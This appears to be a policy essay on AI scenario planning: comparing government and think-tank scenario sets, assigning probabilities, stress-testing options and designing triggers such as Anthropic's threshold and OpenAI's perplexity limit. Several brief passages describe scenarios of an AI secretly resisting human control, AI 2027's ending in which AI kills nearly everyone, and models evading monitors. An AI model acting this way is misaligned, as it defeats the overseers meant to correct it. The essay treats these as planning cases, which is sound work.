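| Transformation Economy | 2026 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
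| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 2023 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | | 2 |
| Take-Off | 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 2023 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | | 1 |
| Augmented Growth | 2026 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but freely available models nearly match the best ones, which helps both small firms and criminals. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, employers replace people with AI and unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task from 2029, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

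The running example probably comes true in Take-Off, where automated research sets off the rapid gains, and may come true a year or so late in Transformation Economy. It fits the other three scenarios less well. In Augmented Growth, agents do much of the research but people still review most work, and in the two slow scenarios AI speeds up research without taking it over.

### What events overtook

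A capability score of 1 means different things in the two sets of scenarios. In the 2023 set, it meant a system that answers when someone asks. By 2026 companies were already selling agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so that minimum was out of date. In the new set, a 1 means a system that writes nearly all code and completes some tasks that would take an expert days. The Government Office for Science notes that even this score means AI substantially better than what existed in 2026.

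The top of the range had also moved. In the 2023 set, the "AGI" of the Knife's Edge scenario could work on one task for several days or weeks. By February 2026 METR had measured a time horizon of 12 hours, and the office saw early signs that it could rise to weeks. METR measures the time a human would need for a task, while the scenario describes how long the AI works, but the work described in the most advanced 2023 scenario was close to the 2026 forecast for a slowdown.

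The annex comparing the sets explains other changes. The office dropped the name "AI Disappoints" because it no longer thought AI likely to disappoint conclusively. It lowered the capability score of the old Wild West story from 3 to 1 because the story now represented a slowdown. It also added Augmented Growth, a comparatively happy scenario of a kind it had left out in 2023.

The 2023 stories also included "turning points" for 2025, which can now be compared with events.

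| Turning point imagined for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict disrupts chip supplies, and only the biggest companies can afford what is left | Unpredictable Advanced AI | The performance of the leading chip clusters kept doubling about every ten months |
| Companies earn more from narrow, specialised AI and shift towards it | AI Disrupts the Workforce | General-purpose systems became agents |
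| Cheap, capable AI from authoritarian states goes on sale worldwide | AI "Wild West" | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable system in January 2025, and China came to lead in models that anyone can download |
| A new architecture calms fears that bigger models will stop improving | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Training models to reason in steps brought large gains without a new architecture |

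Each turning point is part of a scenario, so the ones that didn't happen aren't failed forecasts. Officials can still use them to see which scenarios no longer match events, and few exercises make this so easy to check.

The 2026 scenarios are also becoming dated. In the slow trajectory, AI outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and only in the middle trajectory does it also outperform them in mathematics. The office published the scenarios in June, three months before OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. That solution removes one of the differences between the two trajectories, though the middle one also requires agents that can finish month-long projects.

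### Higher capability, higher adoption

The 2026 scenarios generally assume that better AI leads to more adoption, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. The Government Office for Science acknowledges in its list of limitations that this assumption may fail. Adoption could be low despite high capability if access is very restricted, or if laws, regulation, culture and organisational habits get in the way. Fewer people would then lose their jobs than one would expect from AI's capability alone.

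That is a reasonable caveat, but none of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. Every 2026 scenario with capability of 3 or more has adoption of 4 or 5. The 2023 set did include the combination, in Unpredictable Advanced AI, where capability scored 5 and use only 2 because powerful systems appeared suddenly and large organisations were afraid of them. The office merged that scenario into Take-Off, which shares its theme of AI escaping control, but did not keep the low adoption.

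None of the five scenarios describes a world in which AI can do the work but employers don't use it, though the present looks a good deal like that. According to the office's own evidence, only about one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms used it, even though AI had improved enormously over the previous three years. Adoption may only be delayed, as it was with electricity, but a delay of a few years would still cover most of the time before 2030. A department that tests a retraining scheme on the five scenarios won't learn how the scheme would work in such a world.

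The funder has less reason to worry about that gap, because the running example depends on a handful of AI developers handing over their own experiments. It should worry more that no scenario now pairs top capability with better security. In 2023, the Knife's Edge scenario combined top capability with a safety score of 4, but in 2026 the only scenario with top capability has the lowest possible security. People using the set therefore won't consider a future in which very powerful AI arrives and does what its operators want. In that future, money for oversight tools might have been better spent on something else.

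### Expectations behind the exclusions

A mistaken rule for excluding scenarios can do more damage than a mistaken story, because whatever planners remove from a set is missing from every discussion that uses it. Low adoption and high job displacement, the combination ruled out in the toy case, could occur together if a few very large employers adopted AI and laid off thousands, or if firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them soon. The UK office itself accepts that uneven adoption could displace many workers. The rule holds only if "adoption" means the share of all work that AI does, and if employers never act on expectations.

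*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has been unusually open about its rules for building them. The team started with 25 factors and discarded 16 that were mostly causes or mostly effects of others. One of the original 25, the outcome of the 2024 US presidential election, was settled during the project. The remaining nine factors were yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre gives four rules for removing some of these combinations.

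| Combination removed | Reason given |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and no reliable way to align very capable AI with its developer's goals | Alignment matters less if AI isn't very capable |
| One developer a year ahead of all others, a narrow US lead over China, and no international agreement | The first two can't both be true while companies lead development |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy |
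| An escalating US-China race without automated AI research | Governments wouldn't make AI a security priority without such gains |

The rules leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations. The first and last rules, which both involve automated research, together leave five of the eight ways to answer the questions on research, alignment and rivalry. The rule on leads leaves seven of eight, and the rule on open models leaves three of four. No rule limits the two answers to the question about useful agents. The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future and published five.

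The rule on open models is a choice of emphasis, and the Centre says it did not drop the combination for being unlikely. Readers who see only the five stories can't know this and may conclude that open models always lead to disaster. The rule on the arms race is a judgement about governments. Expectations often drive action, so a country could well enter an AI race because it fears that automated research is coming.

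The rule on leads comes from a more serious problem, the wording of a question. The Centre asks whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. If a Chinese company were two years ahead of everyone, the literal answer would be yes, because the Americans would not be ahead at all. There would also be one clear front-runner, so without an international agreement the rule would exclude that future as impossible. Such a Chinese lead may be unlikely, but the Centre surely didn't mean to rule it out by definition.

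The UK's 2023 scenarios have a similar problem. Their "controlled access" extreme combined big companies, heavy investment and scarce chips, while "open access" combined start-ups, open models and modest investment. By 2026 the largest companies were spending record sums, and open models were matching each leading closed model after about three months. This mixed features of both extremes, a combination the method did not include.

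Scenario reports can also present their assumptions as findings. The UK office lists "AI capabilities will continue to increase" as its first key finding from the scenarios and expert consultation, but it had already defined the lowest score as AI substantially better than today's, so every scenario included an increase. Centre for Future Generations' *Business as usual AI future is impossible warns new scenario analysis* makes a stronger claim of the same kind. AI may well change a great deal, given how quickly it has improved, but five chosen scenarios can't rule out others.

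Planners could guard against this by publishing the list of removed combinations and the reason for each. They could also give each rule to someone who doubts it and ask for one paragraph describing a world that breaks it. If the paragraph is believable, they would restore the combination. In the toy case, describing a world with the large employers and the hiring freeze would take about three sentences.

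### Other designs

Some scenario sets don't use combinations at all.

| Set | Stories | What varies between them | How the builders arrived at them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, 2026 | 5 | Six uncertainties, scored 1 to 5 | Revision of the 2023 combinations with experts |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 5 | Nine yes-or-no questions | Rules, then grouping |
| OECD, 2026 | 4, with 8 variants | The pace of AI progress | Trends and expert interviews |
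| Policy Horizons Canada, 2026 | 4 | Themes of daily life | Research, interviews and an earlier set of 20 insights |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 1, with 2 endings | One decision about whether to slow down | A small team's forecasts |

The OECD's scenarios change one thing at a time. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and scores each on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. Variants change some of the scores. "Forgetful AI", for instance, is a variant of the future in which progress continues. The set is more useful than the UK's to someone who mainly wants to know what AI will be able to do, but it offers less on who will own the systems or how countries will behave, which it leaves to the reader to work out.

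The paper also shows how much a small assumption can matter. In the accelerating future, the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do shrinks by 10% with every doubling. Starting from the paper's figure of seven months for software tasks, a steady pace gives about eight doublings in 57 months, roughly the time from the paper's cutoff in October 2025 to mid-2030, and makes tasks about 280 times longer. The shrinking doubling time gives sixteen doublings over the same period and makes tasks about 65,000 times longer. The same formula gives infinitely many doublings within 70 months, so it can only be a rough guide to a few years of fast progress.

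The slowest scenario in Hobbs and colleagues' paper, "Progress Stalls", can no longer happen as written. In it, AI capabilities in 2030 are largely those of late 2025, but AI has clearly improved since then. Progress could still stall at the level of December 2026, which would leave AI more capable than in the paper's scenario.

The OECD and UK scenario sets agree on a lot, including AI that can finish month-long projects by 2030 if current trends continue. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the UK office lists Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, among its outside advisers, and both documents describe robots that "can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". As with horizon scanning, the funder should count a shared source once.

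*Foresight on AI*, from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, uses short scenes to give readers a feel for possible futures. In a world of constant monitoring, a school dashboard shows a mother that her son is fidgeting 6.3% less than usual and has just taken a 14-minute bathroom break. A newly married woman confesses that she has been with an AI called Ava for three years, and the three of them go to counselling. A park sign warns visitors not to ask AI what to do about a bear. These scenes are good for starting conversations about privacy and trust, which the UK's scores handle poorly. They are not much use for testing an expectation about the pace of technology, because the scenarios on constant monitoring, AI companions and unreliable AI all assume that AI is widespread.

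#### *AI 2027* and its dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells one detailed story instead of presenting a varied set of scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. The company's AI automates coding early in 2027, then research, and is far beyond human ability by about the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, the developers slow down and keep control.

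A single story can explain causes in a way that a table of scores can't. A reader who disagrees with *AI 2027* can point to the month where they think it goes wrong. The Centre for Future Generations drew on an earlier story by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, when looking for factors to track, such as the supply of computing power. But a story with a year in its title reads like a forecast, whatever its writers intend. Kokotajlo's own median forecast was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out.

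In December 2025 the group released a new model that predicted the full automation of coding several years later than its previous model had. In November 2026, after METR's findings on Anthropic, its forecasters moved their dates earlier. The group deserves credit for revising its dates in public, but the changes are a reason not to plan around any one of them. A funder that followed the dates might have cancelled its fellowships in April 2025 and restored them in December, and would now be thinking of cancelling them again, though the account of how automation might happen had hardly changed.

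### Whether scenarios make people less sure

Advocates of scenarios hope that imagining several futures will make people less overconfident. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, reported in 1993 that business students he tested gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. He argued that scenarios offset one bias with another, because a detailed story seems more likely than it should, which helps people take seriously a future they would otherwise have ignored.

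Widening ranges helps only if they were too narrow, which they usually are. Suppose someone's 90% ranges contain the truth 55% of the time, and using scenarios leads them to make every range 50% wider. If the errors follow a bell curve, the new ranges would contain the truth about 74% of the time, a big improvement, though the person would still be overconfident.

The same bias can also do harm. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for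 the invasion and suspension, and 0.14% for the suspension.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported a related effect among political experts. The experts thought through how several possible futures could come about for countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have left. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among the experts with the most flexible thinking, who were normally the better forecasters. They could imagine a way to reach almost any future, and raised the probability of each without lowering the others.

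Later researchers studied decisions as well as confidence. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning made students less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and that those who completed the whole process rated their decisions more highly. People's ratings of their own decisions are weak evidence that the decisions were better. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published experiments with people who worked on transport infrastructure. Using several scenarios did not raise or lower their confidence overall. They rated an investment higher or lower depending on how it performed in the scenario they had just read, and after seeing several scenarios they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

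On this evidence, scenarios can widen the ranges people give, but they don't reliably reduce overconfidence and can make individual futures seem far too likely. The preference for flexibility is the most useful result for the funder, because it came from specialists judging the kind of decision they make at work. None of these experiments shows that people who used scenarios did better over ten or twenty years, which is the benefit claimed for the method.

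The funder can check its own panel for Tetlock's effect by adding up the experts' probabilities. Suppose the experts read a scenario for each period and then give a 30% chance that automated research arrives by the end of 2028, 55% that it arrives between 2029 and 2035, and 45% that it comes later or never. These add up to 130%. The funder could scale them down in proportion to 23%, 42% and 35%, but it would be better to show the experts the total and let them decide which figures to cut.

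### The case for and against probabilities

Most of these scenario sets do not include probabilities. The UK office treats probabilities as outside its scope, citing the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues assign none because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The experiments give some support for leaving probabilities out, since people who have just read a vivid story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. Probabilities can also end discussion too soon, because officials who hear that one future has a 60% chance may plan only for that one.

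Assigning probabilities to scenarios also raises a technical problem. Probabilities add up to 100% only if the futures they describe exclude one another, but the UK's five scenarios overlap, and the office expects the real future to contain parts of all of them. The chance that Take-Off will happen exactly as written, with every detail about drones and rubber-stamped decisions, is practically zero.

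But if planners don't supply probabilities, readers will supply their own, and probably worse ones. Someone who treats the five UK scenarios as equally likely gives 40% to a slowdown, 40% to current trends continuing and 20% to a take-off. One more slow scenario would raise the slowdown to 50% without any new evidence. Planners who avoid numbers also tend to let their opinions show. The nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper expected AI in 2030 to be at the level of "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues", though they thought a wide range was possible. Readers learn which futures the experts consider more likely, but not by how much.

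In 2001, climate scientists argued over whether scenarios should have probabilities, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published emissions scenarios without them. Stephen Schneider complained that policymakers would have to guess the odds and might reach very different conclusions about the danger. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, answered that emissions depend on what people choose to do, so scientists can't give them probabilities as they do for physical quantities. AI scenarios present the same difficulty, since developers may slow down because of what they read.

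Schneider's worry seems the more serious one for a funder that has to spend its money on something, because such a funder can't avoid acting as if some futures were more likely than others. A funder that starts a five-year fellowship scheme is betting that people will still be directing much AI research in 2030, even if nobody has estimated the probability.

The funder can avoid most of these problems by giving probabilities to ranges of something measurable, not to the stories. In the running example, the measure could be the share of a leading developer's research computing power that goes to experiments no person has approved, at the end of 2028. The panel might give 35% to a share below 10%, 35% to one between 10% and 50%, and 30% to anything higher. These ranges cover every possible share without overlapping, so the forecast can be scored. The funder then writes two stories for each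 range, with different causes. For the highest range, one story might describe a technical breakthrough, and the other a price war that leads a developer to stop checking experiments. The panel should settle the probabilities before anyone reads the stories.

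## Stress tests, signposts and triggers

Once the funder has its stories, it can test each option in every story. The Government Office for Science calls this policy stress-testing, or wind tunnelling.

A workshop takes up to two hours. The facilitator spends about 20 minutes presenting the scenarios, with a one-page handout for each, and ten minutes checking that everyone understands the options and their aims. For the next hour, small groups imagine living in a scenario and decide whether each option would be robust there, redundant, or in need of modification. They may not change the scenario to make an option work better. In the last half hour, the facilitator collects the verdicts in a table of options against scenarios, and the whole group discusses them.

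An option that works in every scenario can go ahead. If an option works only in some, the group can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan, and if it works in none, the group needs to rewrite it. The office ran such a workshop for the Environment Agency and the UK environment department, using four scenarios about wireless technology in 2030 to look for ways to make environmental monitoring more resilient.

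The office calls a single workshop "rough and ready". With four scenarios, three options and two groups of eight (the most people it recommends), there are about ten minutes for each verdict. The office also warns that people become defensive about options they favour. To counter this, the funder could have supporters of oversight tools judge the fellowships, and vice versa.

### Scores and regret

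Scores can show how badly an option would fail, which a verdict of "modify" doesn't, if the group treats them with care. Suppose a regulator is choosing between three versions of a rule on automated AI research. The scores below are invented and are out of ten. The figures in brackets are regrets, meaning how far each rule scores below the best rule for that scenario.

| Rule | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
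|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for slow progress | 8 (0) | 3 (3) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Written for take-off | 2 (6) | 5 (1) | 9 (0) | 6 |
| Light, but tightens on a trigger | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 7 (2) | 2 |

The light rule is the best of the three in only one scenario, but it is never more than two points behind the best option. The statistician Leonard Savage called this kind of shortfall regret, and proposed in 1951 that someone who can't estimate probabilities should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the light rule.

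That result depends on several assumptions that the table doesn't show, including that a point stands for the same amount of harm in every scenario. A point lost under slow progress might mean unnecessary paperwork, while a point lost in a take-off might mean a disaster. If a point lost in a take-off stood for more than three times as much harm as a point lost elsewhere, the light rule's largest regret would exceed six, and the rule written for take-off would win.

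Regret also doesn't depend on how likely each future is. A regulator who thought slow progress was more than 60% likely, and otherwise expected continued progress, would get a higher average score from the rule written for slow progress. One who thought take-off had more than a one-in-three chance, and otherwise expected continued progress, would do better on average with the rule written for take-off.

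The light rule scores 7 in a take-off only because its trigger goes off in time. If the trigger failed and the rule scored 1, its largest regret would be 8, and the regulator should choose the rule written for take-off. The light rule has to score more than 3 in a take-off to remain the preferred choice. Anyone who recommends an adaptive policy should therefore test it in a scenario where the trigger fails.

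### The assumptions under a plan

A stress test starts with possible futures, whereas assumption-based planning starts with the plan. RAND developed the method for the US Army, which was planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending trends into a single likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argue that this is reasonable in a stable world but risky after a shock like the end of the Cold War. Their method has five steps:

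1. Find the important assumptions, which are the ones whose failure would force big changes to the plan.
2. Ask which of them could fail within the plan's lifetime, and what might cause that.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which help to prevent an assumption from failing or, if its failure would be welcome, to bring that about.
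5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure.

The last three steps can happen in any order. The hardest part is usually finding the assumptions, because few organisations write them all down. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of Dewar's later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

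The funder's plan for five-year fellowships might rest on the assumptions in this table.

| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will still direct much AI research in 2030 | Agents earn enough trust to spend large budgets alone | The share of a developer's research computing power that agents spend without approval | Campaign for human approval of large experiments | Train fellows to audit AI's work as well as to run experiments |
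| Developers will keep admitting outside evaluators | A developer ends access or redacts more | Evaluators' reports stop or lose their figures | Support a law that requires access | Pay for tests that work on publicly available models |
| Universities will have people to supervise the fellows | Companies hire the supervisors | Senior staff leave for industry | Pay for supervisors' posts | Let several universities share supervisors |

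To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed. The funder could imagine that it is 2029, no leading developer employs people to run experiments, and half the fellows have three years left. It would probably wish that the fellowship contracts included a review after two years, and it can still add one.

In these terms, funding oversight tools would be a hedge, because the tools would be useful if AI took over most research. It would also be a shaping action that helps the first assumption to fail, since good tools might lead developers to hand over work sooner. The funder may still want the tools, but it should consider both effects.

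Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and they call theirs a success by that measure because the Army used it for doctrine and personnel planning. This is a weak test, because people can find a method useful without making better decisions.

### What makes a good trigger

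A signpost indicates that an assumption may be failing, and a trigger also commits people to responding. A trigger worth agreeing on should pass four tests.

| Test | A trigger that passes | A trigger that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | An outside evaluator finds that agents spend 10% of a developer's research computing power without approval | AI becomes good at research |
| Early enough | The share reaches 10% | The share reaches 50% |
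| Hard to game | The evaluator reads the computing logs | The developer counts its own share |
| Tied to a named decision | The funder offers no new fellowships and spends the money on oversight tools | The funder reconsiders its strategy |

How early a trigger has to come depends on how fast the measure is growing and how long people take to react. Suppose the funder wants to have moved the money before the share reaches 50%. The evaluator needs three months to report, and the funder then needs three more to move the money. If the share doubles every five months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/5), or about 2.3, in those six months, so the trigger has to be at 50% divided by 2.3, or about 22%. If the share doubled every two and a half months, the trigger would have to be just under 10%.

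Real growth could be even faster. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its research and development that AI did under high-level supervision doubled roughly every month between March and August 2026. The funder uses a different measure, but at the same pace its trigger would have to be at about 1%. Shortening the six-month delay would then help more than looking for a more sensitive signpost.

#### RAND's two triggers

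Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise any plan that assumes AGI is a long way off if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

The trigger about software projects is fairly early but hard to observe. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, five times the most that METR can now measure reliably, so someone would have to build a test with longer tasks. If the time horizon started at METR's limit in May 2026 and doubled every 207 days, it would reach 80 hours around September 2027. If it grew tenfold a year instead, it would reach 80 hours in January 2027, just as the funder is making its choice.

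The 50% trigger comes too late for the funder because it is nearly the same as the running example. It is also unclear what counts as "substantially" automated, and only the developers can currently measure it.

Both triggers could be gamed. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems, and that the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. They also report that Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking. Developers would be more tempted to game a trigger that mattered more than a ranking.

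Neither trigger specifies a decision, which seems deliberate. Sarma and colleagues recommend "clear reassessment triggers" but warn against treating indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses. They point out that policy did not change dramatically when AI passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years. In their view, thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

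This is a fair warning about automatic responses. But the same history suggests that remarkable results get no response when nobody has agreed on one beforehand. The funder could compromise by committing to a small, reversible step, such as pausing new fellowships for six months.

Sarma and colleagues also advise planners to choose triggers that suit each policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, even before anyone sells the system. Help for workers can wait for job losses or changes in wages, but governments must build the schemes to deliver it beforehand, because that takes years.

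#### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a way to find early warning signs, or "canaries", in the order in which abilities develop. Experts list the milestones leading to an event, then draw arrows from each milestone to those that depend on it. A milestone is a canary if many others depend on it, or if an important one cannot be reached without it.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on AI that matches an average adult at the mental tasks needed for economically relevant work. An earlier study had interviewed 25 experts from several disciplines about what was holding AI back, and Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves. They found three possible canaries: representing things in separate, reusable parts, which they thought underpinned grammar and mathematical reasoning; flexible memory; and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen,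 such as other people's intentions.

These candidates do badly on the first test because they came with no way to measure them. AI has since solved a famous open problem in mathematics, so according to Cremer and Whittlestone's map it should already have acquired separate, reusable representations. Either it did and no warning was triggered, or the map's arrow between the two was wrong, and the map doesn't help us tell which.

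Cremer and Whittlestone presented the map only as an illustration. They warn that reaching a canary might lead to later milestones too quickly for anyone to prepare. They favour a low bar for what counts as a canary because they would rather have some false alarms than miss a warning. They also worry that a good map could show developers what to work on next.

The method is still a good way to choose what to measure. On the funder's canvas, the ability to check agents' results had the most outgoing arrows, so it is the natural canary. An evaluator could measure it by planting errors in a sample of agents' reports and counting how many the developer's checks catch.

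### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

AI companies already use their own thresholds. Anthropic lists its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it plans to manage risks as its models improve. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that in 2025 the policy called for stronger protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up development too much.

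Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and the threshold covers both expected and observed speed-ups. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports on a stock-market filing of 2 November 2026, in which Anthropic said it might meet this threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based both statements on what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen from current ones.

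Infobae reports that Anthropic's data on its own pace arrive late, so the company might not recognise a sharp acceleration until after it had happened. A trigger based on such data could easily come too late, which is a good reason to act on an expected speed-up.

However, an expected speed-up is harder for outsiders to check. METR could compare benchmark scores from before and after October 2025, but it can't observe models that don't exist yet. A company that wanted to avoid crossing the threshold could expect a smaller speed-up. Anthropic did the opposite shortly before its shares went on sale, when it had reasons to appear both advanced and careful, so its motives are hard to judge.

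The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to sort models into tiers of risk and to estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Over several years, a regulator could use these estimates to see whether a company usually expects progress to be slower or faster than it turns out to be.

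Anthropic's threshold is weakest on the last of the four tests, because it is unclear what decision follows from crossing it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi calls the current version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, keeps a roadmap of safety work, and gives its leaders and board a veto over big advances. It can also change the policy at any time.

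On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and no particular incident prompted it.

The threshold probably didn't prompt the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that a filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. If that was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it at least two weeks before saying it had met the threshold.

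### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

To share a limit, several companies would need a measure they all have. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it hasn't seen. Developers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning.

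OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the pretraining loss. On OpenAI's own code, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newer model's to a choice between 2.1.

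Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

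Under this proposal, crossing the line would mean stopping, a consequence that Anthropic's threshold lacks. But according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. Microsoft's AI chief also objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki agrees that this is a problem because developers use different test data, but thinks they could find ways around it.

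On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the equivalent curve for Anthropic. He also raised three objections, the main one being that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures he used, which compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own index of overall ability.

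| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's own curve supports Kaplan here. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although nearly three years of rapid progress separate them. A trigger based on perplexity alone would not have gone off for most of that time.

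Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

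Lawmakers already use an alternative to perplexity, the number of computing operations used to train a model. It is easier to verify, but developers now need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold becomes less useful each year. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer.

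Kaplan would add other measures, including ability after all training, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up research. Pachocki had also mentioned "other measurements", so their positions are closer than the headlines suggest. If the limit applied as soon as any one measure crossed its threshold, a developer would have to game all of them at once to avoid it. But this would cause more false alarms, and each measure would need an agreed threshold, which nobody has yet proposed.

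### Rehearsing the decision

People can agree to a trigger in a calm meeting and behave differently when it goes off. Tabletop exercises, in which participants play the people who would have to decide, can show this beforehand. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods, rated workshops, scenarios and role-plays as perhaps the most promising tools, provided they are realistic and draw on data. That conclusion led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies as the technology advances. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games played over four years. Races between players tended to make the world in the game less stable. International agreements often emerged but were hard to maintain, and players learned how much depended on cybersecurity and on crises that nobody had planned for. These are the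 facilitators' own observations, and the rules may have encouraged some of the behaviour. Nobody has shown that former players make better decisions at work. The funder could still learn something in an afternoon by having one person announce that the 10% trigger has gone off and another argue, as a university would, for carrying on with the fellowships.

### Too late, or renegotiated

One objection to almost every trigger is that it will go off too late. The evidence for this is strong when a measure doubles every month or two and data take months to arrive. Planners can set the trigger level lower, act on expected changes, or shorten their own delays. Each has drawbacks; for example, low levels produce false alarms, and expectations are hard to check. It helps to use a series of triggers that starts with cheap, reversible steps and moves up to expensive ones, because a false alarm at the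 lowest level then does little harm. But if progress is fast enough to pass every trigger level within one reporting period, no trigger will work, and the funder has to buy in advance whatever it would need.

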